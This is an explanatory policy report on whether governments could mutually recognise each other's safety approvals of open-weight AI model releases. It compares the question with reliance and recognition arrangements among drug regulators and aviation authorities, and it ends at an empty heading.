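# Could countries recognise each other's approvals of open-weight AI releases, as they do for drugs and aircraft?

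## What is mutual recognition, and what would it mean for an AI model?

Mutual recognition is an arrangement between governments in which each accepts certain tests, inspections or certificates from the other as if its own officials had produced them. Regulators of medicines, aircraft, telephones and electrical goods have worked this way for decades, mainly to avoid checking the same product twice. For AI models, mutual recognition is still only a proposal.

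Suppose a developer in country A has trained a powerful model and wants to release it as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run, alter and share. Country A's authority tests the model, finds it safe enough and issues a release approval, an official decision that the developer may publish it. Nine other countries have their own safety authorities or are building them, and each must decide how far to rely on A's work. Each could accept the approval outright, use A's test results to reach its own decision, or repeat the whole assessment.

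### Four degrees of cooperation

Recognition is the most demanding of four ways two authorities can cooperate. The examples in the table and much of the vocabulary come from the World Health Organization's guidance for drug and device regulators, *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (WHO, 2021).

| Degree | What country B does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Receives A's reports and warnings, with no duty to act on them | One drug regulator sends another its confidential assessment of a medicine |
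| Harmonisation | Agrees common technical requirements with A, but not to accept A's decisions | European, American and Japanese drug regulators align their requirements through a standing international council |
| Reliance | Gives weight to A's assessment and then takes its own decision | Southern African regulators assess medicines jointly and treat the outcome as a recommendation |
| Recognition | Accepts A's finding or decision without assessing the product again | EU member states have had a procedure for recognising each other's drug approvals since 1995 |

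The most important distinction is between reliance and recognition. An authority that relies on a foreign assessment gives it significant weight but makes its own decision and is solely responsible for it. An authority that recognises a foreign decision accepts it without a second assessment, which usually requires a formal, binding legal basis. Recognition need not be mutual, since a small country can accept a large one's decisions to save work even if the large country does not accept its decisions in return.

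Under reliance, how much B's authority does itself varies widely. At a minimum, it confirms that the product is the one A assessed. It may also check whether A's conclusions hold under local conditions, do a shorter review of A's data, or divide the work with A from the start.

Harmonisation concerns rules, so it is a poor guide to how far two countries trust each other's work. Two countries can write identical rules without accepting any of each other's certificates. In trade, countries commonly accept each other's test certificates while keeping different rules.

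### What a country can recognise

A country that signs a mutual recognition agreement has to specify what it will accept. There are four candidates:

- A test result. For an AI model this might be a figure for how often it completed a simulated cyberattack. B accepts the figure and does not run the test again.
- An inspection of a site or company. Drug regulators have shared the outcomes of factory inspections for years. The AI counterpart would be a visit to the developer, to check how it ran its tests or how well it guards its unpublished models.
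- The competence of a laboratory or regulator. B satisfies itself once that a body in A does sound work, and then accepts what that body produces without examining every piece.
- A final approval. B treats A's decision that a medicine may go on sale, or that a model may go online, as its own.

These forms of recognition differ in how much control a country gives up. If country B accepts country A's test results, its inspections or the competence of its laboratories, B can still decide for itself how much risk to accept. For example, the two countries might agree that a model completes a given attack one time in five but disagree about whether the model should be released. If B recognises A's final approvals, it leaves that decision to A as well.

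Most agreements in force stop well short of this. *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation* (Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans, 2016), a study for the OECD, counted more than 130 mutual recognition agreements. Typically, the importing country first checks that a laboratory in the exporting country is competent. That laboratory then tests the product against the importing country's rules, and the product enters without a second test. The importing country keeps its own safety objectives and procedures, and recognises only that the foreign laboratory can apply them.

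The same study found only two schemes in which countries recognise each other's rules, so that goods made to one country's requirements have free access to the other's market: the EU's internal market and the arrangement between Australia and New Zealand. Both rest on unusually deep economic integration. The European Commission also permanently monitors the EU's scheme, and a court enforces it. Countries B to J would have no comparable integration or institutions.

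Recognition of another country's final approval is the rarest kind of mutual recognition, but AI policy papers can make it seem like the usual kind. *Towards Adaptive AI Governance* (2025), for example, proposes mutual recognition agreements under which an AI system certified in one region could operate in another, provided that it meets a shared baseline. The term is also ambiguous. In the definition that WHO borrows from the OECD, mutual recognition first means that states uphold each other's legal decisions, and in the next sentence that they accept each other's conformity assessments, which only check whether something meets a set of requirements.

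The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China, recommends a more cautious sequence in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026). Countries would first compare methods and run joint evaluations, and only later "gradually explore" mutual recognition, which would cover test results rather than approvals.

### What publishing a model's weights means

A large AI model is stored as a very big file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model gives useful answers. Anyone who has the file and fairly ordinary software to run it has the model.

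The Chinese company Moonshot AI recently offered the same model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in both ways, first through its servers and then as a download. The programmer Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that at its release on 23 October 2026, customers could reach the model only through Moonshot's servers, and that the company promised the full weights by 4 November. With this kind of access, a user sends a request over the internet, and the company's computers run the model and return the answer. The company can keep records, filter requests, cut off a customer or replace the model overnight. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that Moonshot put the weights on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, in early November. Anyone who downloads them can now run the model without using Moonshot's machines or the company knowing.

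Not just anyone can run the model, which has 2.8 trillion weights. 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, calculated for a Chinese technology news site that the weights fill about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, and 1.4 terabytes when compressed to half a byte each. Practically no home computer could run a model that size, but a university, a company or a criminal group with money for rented servers could. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, conclude that well-resourced actors pose most of the danger from the largest open-weight models, because running and retraining them takes computing power and skill.

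People download models so they can keep medical or legal data on their own premises, adapt a model to languages that the big companies neglect, or study its inner workings in ways that access through a server does not permit. They can also retrain a model to stop refusing harmful requests, and then publish the altered version. Safeguards can even weaken by accident. Tse and colleagues point to research in which retraining on harmless, commonly used data eroded a model's safety training.

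The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes seven levels of openness, from models that no outsider can use, through models available by app or programming interface, to models whose weights, training data and code are released without restrictions. Most models that people call "open source" are only open-weight, because the developer keeps the training data and training code private. For a safety authority, the decisive step is making the weights downloadable, since nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

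These models are also close to the best that exist. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, estimates that the strongest open-weight models have lagged the strongest closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Countries B to J would therefore be deciding about capabilities that were at the frontier about four months earlier.

Drug regulators rely on a foreign assessment only if the product is essentially the same in both countries. For WHO, sameness includes the composition, the manufacturing process, the intended use and the conditions of use. Composition is easier to check for model weights than for a drug, because a short digital fingerprint can prove that two files are identical. The conditions of use are harder to keep the same. On the developer's servers, filters outside the model catch some harmful requests, but anyone who holds the weights can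 run the model without those filters. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of research aims for the field, therefore holds that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to examine what it can do after malicious retraining.

A finding that a model is safe on its developer's servers does not carry over to the published file, even though the weights are the same. If country A's authority tested only the hosted version, country B has very little to recognise. A later version with different weights would also need a new review. Medical device regulators face a similar issue, and their international forum, IMDRF (2026), includes changes to a device among the things for which one authority can rely on another's review.

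### Why governments want recognition, and what they risk

The most obvious reason for mutual recognition is to avoid duplicate testing. If ten authorities each want to examine a model before publication, the developer has to give ten teams access to it, and each team has to build and run much the same tests. Recognition can also speed up approval. Patients get a drug sooner when their regulator can rely on another regulator's review. With an open-weight model, the first to benefit would be the developer, who could otherwise have to wait for the slowest of the ten authorities.

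Some small authorities also use reliance to obtain expertise they lack at home. Many countries would be in that position with AI. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026 and found that fewer than 40 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for adversarial testing and safety audits. If a country without such arrangements did not use A's tests, it might in practice have no tests to rely on.

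Supporters of mutual recognition tend to overestimate how certain its savings are. Correia de Brito and colleagues found that the agreements seem to increase trade, but the evidence was often weak, and hardly anyone had measured testing costs with and without an agreement. Most of the cost of technical barriers to trade, which arise when countries regulate the same product differently, came from differences between the rules themselves, which an ordinary mutual recognition agreement doesn't change. The agreements were also slow and costly to negotiate. APACMed (2026), a trade association for medical technology in the Asia-Pacific region, complains that governments sometimes judge their reliance programmes by the number of agreements signed rather than by the time saved.

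These gains come with one large risk, because a country that accepts another's work also accepts its mistakes. If A's authority misses a dangerous capability and nine other countries have agreed not to repeat its tests, all ten miss it. Repeated testing is wasteful, but some of the repetition gives a second chance to notice an error. With a faulty medicine, B can at least withdraw it from sale after learning of the fault.

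Governments worry about their authority too. APACMed reports fears that reliance dilutes national decision-making, although under reliance the final decision stays at home. The fear is better founded for recognition of approvals, which does move the decision abroad. Standards may also drift downwards. Howell and Ifayemi, in *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency*, a study for the non-profit Partnership on AI, warn that countries trying to align their rules may settle on the lowest common denominator. They are writing about the documentation that developers must provide, but the temptation would be at least as strong in safety testing, where a stricter threshold can keep a popular model off the market.

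However, an arrangement that made every release slow and uncertain would also be a failure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* acknowledges that publishing the weights of some models could enable acute misuse, while withholding those of others could hold back open science or concentrate a great deal of power.

### Three conditions

Countries B to J could sensibly accept A's work only if they had standards comparable to A's, trusted A's authority and had a way to refuse.

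Standards have to be comparable because A's finding of "safe" is of little use to B unless B knows what A measured and what threshold it applied. WHO notes that regulators usually have to show that their systems are equivalent before they can recognise each other's decisions. Trade agreements often avoid this requirement by having the foreign laboratory test against the importer's own rules, but that works only if the importer has rules precise enough to test against. Methods for evaluating AI models are still unsettled. According to the World Internet Conference, the same model may receive different verdicts when evaluators use different risk categories, benchmarks or attack exercises.

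Trust between regulators depends partly on competence and partly on familiarity. WHO advises regulators to build it in stages, exchanging assessment reports before doing joint assessments, and perhaps starting with lower-risk products. It also advises them to publish a list of the foreign authorities they rely on and their criteria for choosing them. All of this depends on B being able to read A's full assessment, which confidentiality often prevents even for medicines.

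The remaining condition is that a country that accepts foreign findings must be able to reject a particular finding it believes is wrong. Agreements on goods can take this condition for granted more easily than the others. Negotiators can include a safeguard clause, which lets a party suspend recognition or block a product when it sees a danger. Physical products also pass through an import gate, the legal and physical point at which officials can turn them away. Published weights pass through no such gate, so a refusal by countries B to J would have little effect unless it came before the developer in A uploaded the file.

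## How do drug regulators rely on each other's work?

Anyone who wants to sell a medicine has to convince a regulator that it does more good than harm and that the factory makes it properly every time. Regulators share their work on manufacturing far more readily than their work on benefits and harms. A report that a factory's air filters are dirty is about as useful to a regulator in Washington as to one in Lisbon, but regulators usually decide for themselves whether a drug's benefits outweigh its side effects.

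### One dossier, many verdicts

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) writes common technical rules for medicines. Regulators and drug industry associations from Europe, Japan and the United States founded it in 1990. By June 2026 it had 25 members and 43 observers, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* (2026). Companies have an unusually strong position in it. EFPIA, the federation of European drug makers, votes in the ICH assembly and appoints experts to all its working groups. Regulators still have the final say on guidelines, according to ICH's anniversary history (2021).

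When Nigeria and South Africa became members in November 2025, SBE News (2025) reported that a national regulator must implement at least three basic guidelines before it can join. These cover how long a medicine keeps, how companies make active ingredients and how they run clinical trials.

A new guideline takes five steps:

1. A working group of experts drafts a technical document and signs it once everyone agrees.
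2. The assembly confirms that there is enough scientific consensus to go on, and the regulators adopt the document as a draft guideline. RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, lists these as two separate sub-steps.
3. Each regulator publishes the draft at home and collects comments under its own procedures. For companies outside the working groups, this is the main chance to object, as ISPE, a society of pharmaceutical engineers, points out.
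4. The regulators adopt the final text.
5. Each regulator puts the text into force in its own country.

ICH's best-known product is the Common Technical Document, a standard layout for the file a company submits to get permission to sell a medicine. Four of its five parts are the same everywhere: summaries, evidence on the medicine's quality, laboratory and animal studies, and trials in people. The other part holds each region's own forms and labels. According to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), regulators in all ICH regions accept the electronic version, and ICH has about 70 guidelines in total.

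A company can therefore send nearly the same file to the American, European and Japanese regulators, but they haven't agreed to reach the same verdict on it. Members must implement ICH's guidelines, which cover how to run tests and present results. Approval also depends on questions the guidelines don't settle, such as how much benefit justifies a given risk, or whether a trial measured something that matters to patients. In 2021, for example, the FDA approved aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, but the scientific committee of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) recommended against it.

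An AI counterpart would be a standard format for safety test reports. It would spare developers from rewriting the same report for each country and make it easier for one country to read what another had done.

### An inspectors' treaty and its looser successor

Binding recognition began with factory inspections. Inspectors check that factories follow good manufacturing practice, the rules on premises, staff, equipment, hygiene and records that keep every batch of a medicine up to standard. Ten European countries concluded the European Free Trade Association's *Convention for the Mutual Recognition of Inspections* in 1970. Under Article 7, they accept an inspection by the manufacturing country's authority as equivalent to their own if they receive full information.

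That proviso mattered because a manufacturer could forbid its home authority to share information about its factory. The importing country could then treat the product as lacking full information, and no longer had to recognise the inspection.

The convention grew to 18 countries. Officials realised in the early 1990s that it was incompatible with European law, so no new country could join after Australia did in January 1993. In 1995 the members set up an informal scheme to run beside it, and the two together are called PIC/S.

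The scheme dropped the duty to recognise other members' inspections. Its members are authorities rather than states. PIC/S's *Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme* (2019) leaves them free to share or withhold information and to use what they receive as they see fit, with "no obligation to accept the conclusions" of another member. In November 2026, PIC/S adopted a new version that puts more emphasis on reliance between inspectorates but is still not legally binding.

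PIC/S membership reached 57 authorities in January 2026. PharmTech's *Inside PIC/S* attributes the growth to the move from a binding treaty to an informal arrangement, and calls this a paradox. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because European law had closed the treaty to new members and nobody knows how many would have accepted its binding duty.

PIC/S requires each member to have a competent inspectorate, and it checks this closely. Its *Guidelines for Accession to the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme* (2025) sets out the procedure. An applicant fills in a questionnaire, assesses itself against a checklist of 78 indicators and submits its laws and procedures. A rapporteur from an existing member reads the file with one or more colleagues. An audit team then visits, examines how the inspectorate manages its own quality and watches its inspectors at work in two or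 more companies. The applicant corrects any problems the team finds, a compliance committee reviews the report, and every existing member must consent.

Joining PIC/S should take no more than six years. Jordan's regulator took five. PIC/S received its complete application in January 2021, sent an audit team in April 2025 and admitted it on 1 January 2026. If two members have assessed an applicant within the past five years, PIC/S can rely on their reports instead of sending an audit team.

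Older members must also be reassessed regularly, but this requirement came late. According to an OECD profile, PIC/S had no formal procedures before 2000 apart from its accession guidelines. So for about three decades, trust between members depended heavily on the first check and on inspectors knowing one another. PIC/S still helps inspectors get to know one another through joint visits. According to a PIC/S brochure, three inspectors from three countries watch an inspection in each country and compare how they interpret the rules.

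### Why the EU-US agreement took two decades

The United States and the EU signed a general mutual recognition agreement in 1998, with an annex on drug factories. The *EC-U.S. MRA Sectoral Annex for Pharmaceutical Good Manufacturing Practices (GMPs)* gave the two sides three years to establish that their inspection systems were equivalent, after which each would normally endorse the other's inspection reports. Both sides acknowledge that this never fully happened.

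GAO's *Mutual Recognition Agreement* (1999), a letter to Congress from its auditors, found that eight months into the transition, the FDA had a plan but no method for deciding whether a foreign regulatory system qualified. The annex listed about 30 criteria, but the FDA had not decided how to apply them to 15 national systems, or which features of its own system a foreign one had to share. It expected the work to take about 125 staff-years and cost about $10 million over four years. The two sides also defined good manufacturing practice differently, and in June 1999 they agreed to keep both definitions.

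The FDA's task then grew as the EU expanded, from 15 members in 1998 to 28 by the time the FDA had assessed them all. PharmTech pointed out that the FDA had to assess every country's regulator, while the EU had to assess only the FDA. The FDA would not treat the EU as a single unit because EU law leaves each country some discretion in how it runs inspections, according to the FDA's *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement Frequently Asked Questions and Answers* (2023).

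Secrecy was another obstacle. Inspection reports can contain trade secrets, and until 2012 the FDA needed the company's written consent to share them with foreign governments. Congress then dropped that requirement for certain kinds of trade secrets, but the FDA must still first certify that the other government can protect them and obtain its written promise to do so.

EU countries were already auditing one another's inspectorates, using 78 indicators based on the PIC/S checklist, and these audits provided a way out. In 2014 the EU invited the FDA to observe them, which gave the FDA a common standard to start from that it had lacked in 1999. FDA experts observed an audit of each of the 28 inspectorates, according to the agency's account in *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex* (Abdoo, 2019).

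The new annex, in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Decision No 1/2017* (2017), made this a routine. For each country, the FDA read the audit report, four inspection reports, a conflict-of-interest questionnaire, inspectors' training files and a list of the country's factories. It had 70 days from receiving the English translation. Its two teams could assess two countries at a time.

The annex also put pressure on the FDA to finish its assessments. Its main provisions would apply only once the FDA had assessed eight authorities, and FDA (2017) announced the first eight on 31 October 2017, the day before the planned start. If the FDA had received all the paperwork and still not finished by 15 July 2019, the annex would have lapsed. The last country, Slovakia, passed on 11 July, according to EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026).

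A comparison of the two annexes suggests another reason why the second succeeded. It left each side with more control.

| | 1998 annex | 2017 annex |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether a regulator qualifies | A joint committee, by unanimous consent | Each side decides for itself |
| Criteria | About 30 | Seven |
| What the importing side accepts | The inspection report, normally including its verdict on compliance | The facts found in the inspection |
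| When recognition starts | After a three-year transition | Once the FDA has assessed eight authorities |
| How a side suspends a regulator | It raises the matter in committee; suspension follows after 30 days without agreement | It suspends the regulator itself and gives written reasons |

The third row matters most for AI. Although the agreement has "mutual recognition" in its title, accepting a document under the 2017 annex means relying on its factual findings, and each side still draws its own conclusions from them. If an inspector finds serious faults, the EU may issue a statement of non-compliance, after which the factory's products can no longer be sold in the EU. The FDA may send a warning letter, which is only advisory. A similar agreement for AI releases would have countries share safety findings but decide separately whether to approve each release.

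The agreement does not cover the approval of medicines, and the FDA does not routinely hand over some inspections because it considers them too close to approval. Before it approves a medicine, it may visit the factory to check the data in the application. Such an inspection has to fit the application, so the FDA wants to understand its partners' equivalent programmes thoroughly before relying on them.

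Either side can still reject a particular report if, for example, it contains inconsistencies or faulty products have turned up on the market, but it must give reasons. Either side can also inspect a factory in the other's territory at any time, though such visits should be exceptional and the host regulator can come along. The FDA accepts that two good inspectors may find different faults in the same factory, since each sees it only on the day of the visit.

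The agreement has widened slowly. It was extended to veterinary medicines in May 2023, but the FDA finished assessing the EU's veterinary regulators only in May 2026. In June 2026 it still didn't cover human vaccines or products made from blood plasma, although the annex required the joint committee to consider including them by July 2022. Since October 2025, EU regulators may also rely on FDA inspections in other countries, case by case.

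By December 2019 the FDA had deferred 157 inspections in the EU after reading European reports, according to Abdoo. Importers in the EU no longer have to retest batches of human medicines from the United States if the manufacturer has tested them there and supplies a certificate. Both changes save effort, but the number of deferred inspections doesn't show whether regulators catch as many faults as before. At the FDA's request, a committee of the US National Academies studied such agreements around the world and found surprisingly little data on how well they worked.

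For AI, the number of assessments would be a serious problem. If ten authorities each insisted on assessing the other nine, they would have to do 90 assessments. Shared audits like those of PIC/S would reduce that to ten, one for each authority, as long as everyone trusted the auditors. The FDA's experience suggests that large countries would still want to observe the audits and then check for themselves.

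### Recognising an approval inside the EU

EU countries have gone further among themselves. A company that holds an approval for a medicine in one member state can ask others to recognise it. Under Directive 2001/83/EC, the EU's code on human medicines, the country that gave the first approval becomes the reference member state and sends the others its assessment report and the approved product information. They then have 90 days to accept. A similar procedure, based on a draft report, covers medicines that no member state has yet approved.

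A country can refuse only on grounds of a "potential serious risk to public health", and it must explain its reasons in detail. European Commission guidance from 2006 defines this as a significant probability that a serious hazard from the medicine, in its proposed use, will affect public health. A refusal starts a dispute procedure that ends in a decision binding on everyone.

| Stage | Who acts | Time limit |
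|---|---|---|
| Prepare or update the assessment report | Reference member state | 90 days |
| Accept the report or object | The other countries where the company has applied | 90 days |
| Try to settle an objection | Coordination group of the member states | 60 days |
| Give a scientific opinion if they cannot agree | EMA's committee for human medicines | 60 days |
| Draft a decision | European Commission | 15 days from receiving the opinion |
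| Carry out the final decision | The countries concerned, including the reference member state | 30 days |

If the member states agree at the start, each issues its own approval within 30 days and the later stages aren't needed. If even one objects, the dispute can end in a Commission decision that binds both the objecting country and the reference member state, which may have to alter or revoke the approval it has already given.

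While the dispute continues, countries that have accepted the report may let the medicine go on sale if the company asks, and the objecting country keeps it off its own market. Countries could not confine an open-weight release to those that had accepted it.

The time limits would also be hard to transfer. A disputed case that uses all of them takes 300 days, excluding pauses while the company answers questions, before the Commission begins its draft. That is more than twice Epoch AI's estimate of the lag between the best open-weight and closed models. Governments might decide that a dangerous model should wait that long, but for most releases the delay would be close to a refusal.

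The EU's mutual recognition procedure mostly handles generic copies and other medicines whose active ingredients doctors have used for years. Biotechnology products, new cancer drugs and several other classes of new medicine go through a single central authorisation instead. A country takes a much smaller risk when it accepts a neighbour's approval of a generic painkiller than when it accepts an approval of an AI model with capabilities nobody has seen before.

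### Sharing the review but keeping the decision

Some regulators assess drugs together without committing to reach the same decision. Project Orbis, which the FDA's cancer centre launched in 2019, lets a company submit a cancer drug to several regulators at about the same time. Australia, Brazil, Canada, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Kingdom have taken part. Reviewers discuss the application, and then each regulator makes its own decision.

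The Access Consortium is a group of drug regulators from Australia, Canada, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. They can split the review of an application, so that one assesses the manufacturing data and another the clinical trials. They can also comment on each other's reports before each makes its own decision. The heads of the five agencies have also said they want to rely more on each other's factory inspections, according to *Broader Acceptance of GMP Inspection Reports from PIC/S Countries*.

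AI authorities could probably copy this arrangement sooner than the others. It requires confidentiality agreements and a developer willing to give several teams access at once, but each authority still makes its own decision. It also preserves some of the chance for a second authority to catch an error, since several review the evidence before publication. As a result, it saves less work, and it offers no way to settle disagreements.

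### What the system depends on

IFPMA's *Advancing GMP inspection reliance from pilots to practice* (2026), a position paper from the research-based drug industry, lists four things that make reliance on inspections possible: similar manufacturing standards, experience from joint pilots, networks of inspectorates and a legal basis. The industry stands to gain from fewer inspections, but the history mostly supports the list.

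Regulators that rely heavily on each other either share law or have worked together for a long time. EU countries share a common code on medicines, and the European Commission can settle disputes. The FDA and the European inspectorates had no such authority above them. They needed years of joint work, and a standard that PIC/S members had developed over decades, before the FDA would defer its own inspections. AI authorities have no shared law and no comparable history of working together.

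AI authorities also lack methods that stay the same for long. The EU and PIC/S guides to good manufacturing practice have developed in parallel since 1989 and are practically identical. When the EU revised the part on reference and retention samples in 2026, PIC/S made the same change, and both versions came into force that September. Inspectors could learn the new part and apply the rest as before. Because the rules change so slowly, regulators can spend years assessing one another and still find the results useful. An AI authority that took five years to qualify, as Jordan's drug regulator did, would by then be testing very different models with very different methods.

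IFPMA's list leaves out the regulator's control over its own market, perhaps because the drug industry takes it for granted. The safeguard clause of the 1998 annex let an importing country detain a medicine at the border, stop its distribution or withdraw batches already on sale. The 2017 annex preserves each country's right to protect health at the level it thinks appropriate, and both sides maintain alert systems for defects and recalls. PIC/S members warn one another of dangerous batches so each can remove them from its own market. These powers limit the harm when a regulator has relied on a poor inspection report.

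## How do aviation authorities accept each other's aircraft?

Aircraft cross borders every day, so governments needed a rule on foreign certificates long before drug regulators began to exchange inspection reports. In December 1944 they agreed on one for aircraft that fly in from abroad, in the Convention on International Civil Aviation, usually called the Chicago Convention. Separate agreements, many of them between pairs of authorities, cover foreign designs that a country's own airlines want to buy and register.

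### What the Chicago Convention requires

Every aircraft on an international flight must carry a certificate of airworthiness that its country of registration has issued or validated. Article 33 of the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (ICAO, 2000) requires other member states to recognise that certificate if the requirements behind it are at least as strict as the convention's minimum standards. A Brazilian airliner can therefore land in Kenya without Kenyan engineers first approving its design.

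The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which the convention created, adopts the minimum standards but does not certify aircraft. National authorities write the standards into their own rules, examine the aircraft and issue the certificates. The airworthiness standards are in Annex 8 to the convention.

Members promise to make their rules as uniform as practicable, but under Article 38 a country can depart from a standard if it notifies ICAO. An aircraft that falls short of a standard has the shortfall noted on its certificate. Article 40, reprinted in *Chicago Conference* (2013), bars such an aircraft from international flights unless each country it enters gives permission.

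Article 33 is a rare case of countries recognising a final approval, and nearly every country has signed up to it. It applies only to certificates from the country where the aircraft is registered. If a Kenyan airline buys the same model and registers it in Kenya, Kenya has to issue or validate a certificate itself, and Article 33 does not oblige it to accept the design.

Downloading a model's weights is more like buying an aircraft than receiving a visiting one, because the weights stay in country B. A visiting Brazilian airliner flies home and remains under Brazilian supervision even while abroad.

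### Why a country reviews a foreign design

An aircraft needs three main approvals before it carries passengers:

| Approval | What it covers | Who issues it |
|---|---|---|
| Type certificate | The design of a model | The authority of the state of design |
| Production approval | The factory and its quality system | The authority of the state of manufacture |
| Certificate of airworthiness | One individual aircraft | The authority of the state of registry |

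The state of design is the country with legal authority over the company responsible for an aircraft's design. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) carries out this role for American designs, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does so on behalf of all EU member states.

The closest match to a release approval is the type certificate, which approves an aircraft's design. An AI release needs no equivalent of the checks on factories and individual aircraft, because every copy of a weights file is the same. Authorities are most reluctant to rely on each other's decisions when it comes to type certificates. Before an aircraft of foreign design can join the national register, the importing authority normally validates the design through a limited review, once the foreign authority has certified it or is about to.

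Even the FAA and EASA, which have worked together for many years, validate each other's new aircraft. One reason is that their rules differ, with American rules stricter on some points and European rules on others. Under the two authorities' *Technical Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness and Environmental Certification*, each lists the points on which meeting its own standard would require changes to the design or manuals, extra tests or limits on operation. Another reason is that the importing authority has to oversee the aircraft once local airlines fly it, possibly for decades, so its staff need to understand the design.

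### How the United States chooses its partners

The usual American arrangement is a bilateral aviation safety agreement, which has two layers. The two governments sign an executive agreement committing them to cooperate. Under it, their aviation authorities sign implementation procedures that set out which approvals each will accept and how. Congress doesn't ratify these agreements, and Aviation Week points out that they cannot override American law or the FAA's own regulations.

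The FAA's *Generic Steps for Obtaining a Bilateral Aviation Safety Agreement-Implementation Procedure for Airworthiness* describes the route to an agreement:

1. The foreign government sends the State Department a diplomatic note explaining why it needs one. The United States considers only countries whose manufacturers have aviation products to export to it.
2. A group of American departments and agencies, including Defense, Treasury and Commerce, decides whether an agreement would fit US policy towards that country.
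3. The FAA visits, to confirm that a suitable product is under development and that an independent authority exists to judge it. The country must also have the FAA's top safety rating.
4. The foreign authority agrees to pay for the FAA's time and travel.
5. The FAA assesses the authority, which typically takes three to seven years. It studies the country's laws, checks whether officials follow their own written procedures and evaluates how well they understand American standards.
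6. If the authority passes, diplomats negotiate the executive agreement and the two authorities work out the procedures.

Foreign policy can therefore stop an agreement before any engineer has examined the foreign authority.

During the assessment, the FAA may also carry out a shadow certification, in which it watches the other authority certify a real product against American standards. Similarly, before country B's AI authority accepted country A's findings, its staff could watch A's testers examine one model against B's requirements. They would learn more this way than from a questionnaire.

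The incentive to seek such an agreement would be harder to reproduce for open-weight AI. According to the FAA's *Bilateral Agreements*, a manufacturer in a country without an agreement generally cannot export aircraft directly to the United States for ordinary use. Access to that market is a good reason to accept years of scrutiny. Published weights reach foreign users without any agreement, so a government would have less to gain from letting foreign officials examine its AI authority.

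### The agreement between the EU and the United States

The United States and the EU signed their agreement in June 2008, and it entered into force on 1 May 2011, according to European Sources Online. The United States already had agreements with 15 of the EU's members, the oldest dating from 1957, and the new agreement required the parties to amend or end them.

EASA's *Consolidated Version of the Agreement Between the USA and the EU* (2025) commits each side to accept the other's approvals and findings of compliance, but generally not the other's rules. When EASA checks a European aircraft for the American market, it applies American requirements. If the two authorities disagree about what a requirement means, the interpretation of the authority whose requirement it is prevails. Most mutual recognition agreements for goods work similarly. Country A could likewise test a model against both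 its own threshold and Country B's, so the two countries would not have to agree on a common one.

Two boards run the US-EU agreement. The FAA and the European Commission chair the Bilateral Oversight Board, where each side has one vote and decisions require consensus. A lower board of certification officials from the FAA and EASA writes the detailed procedures, which change often. The seventh revision took effect in November 2023, and an amendment to it took effect in June 2025, according to the FAA's *US-EU Safety Agreement*.

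The authorities also keep checking each other. Each may take part in the other's internal quality audits, and every year each examines a sample of the approvals it has accepted from the other without review. The results help the authorities revise the procedures and train staff, but neither authority may use them to question an earlier approval unless it finds an unsafe condition or a breach of the environmental requirements.

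A side that loses confidence has three options:

| Option | Condition | When it takes effect | Earlier approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency measure | A threat to safety | At once; the other side must hear of it within 15 days | The measure can restrict their use |
| Suspension of acceptance | Failed consultations and written reasons | 30 days after notice | Remain valid |
| Termination of the agreement | None | 60 days after notice | Remain valid |

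The emergency power is the agreement's safeguard clause. It makes the other two options less risky because a country can stop a dangerous aircraft from flying while leaving old approvals formally valid.

### Which approvals get a second review

The procedures divide approvals among three routes:

| Route | Typical cases | What the importing authority does | Limit on its involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
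| Acceptance | Minor design changes, repair designs, standard equipment | Treats the foreign approval as sufficient | No application, review or fee |
| Streamlined validation | Routine changes that need a new certificate; most piston engines and propellers | Checks that the paperwork is complete and issues its own certificate | Eight working hours for a type certificate, four for a change |
| Technical validation | New aircraft types, jet engines, changes with unfamiliar features | Reviews selected points and relies on the exporting authority for the rest | A quarter of the work of a full certification |

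Acceptance is full recognition, and technical validation is reliance. Streamlined validation is close to recognition because the importing authority, though it issues its own certificate, must accept the other authority's statement that the design complies. It has 20 working days to do so for a type certificate and 15 for a change.

A major design change goes to technical validation if it involves, for example:

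- technology that is new to the importing authority as a whole, or a use of familiar technology that calls its principles into question;
- a method of showing compliance that the two authorities haven't already agreed on;
- a new exemption from a rule, or a special rule for a feature that the existing ones do not cover adequately;
- a subject on the importing authority's published list of safety concerns;
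- a matter on which the importing authority has previously ordered a correction without the other's agreement.

The exporting authority decides which route applies. The importing authority must follow that decision even if it has doubts, but it can raise them in a later review.

In a technical validation, the importing authority writes a work plan listing the points it will examine. Its staff must justify any review of a test report and get their managers' approval. If the plan goes beyond the agreed triggers, the exporting authority contests it. Without these limits, engineers who found a design interesting could repeat most of the original certification.

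The savings have come slowly. An authority that validates a new aircraft may charge 95 per cent of its normal certification fee until the Bilateral Oversight Board confirms that both sides have cut their involvement enough. After that, it may charge no more than a quarter. EASA's February 2025 list of board decisions includes a 2019 confirmation for routine supplemental type certificates, which approve major modifications, but none for technical validation.

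A powerful new AI model would probably meet several of these triggers. It would have capabilities that the authorities had not seen before, and testers would often need new methods to measure them. If countries copied the aviation rules, most important releases would go to technical validation. Automatic acceptance might cover little more than minor updates and compressed copies of models that both authorities had already reviewed.

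### One jet from application to foreign approval

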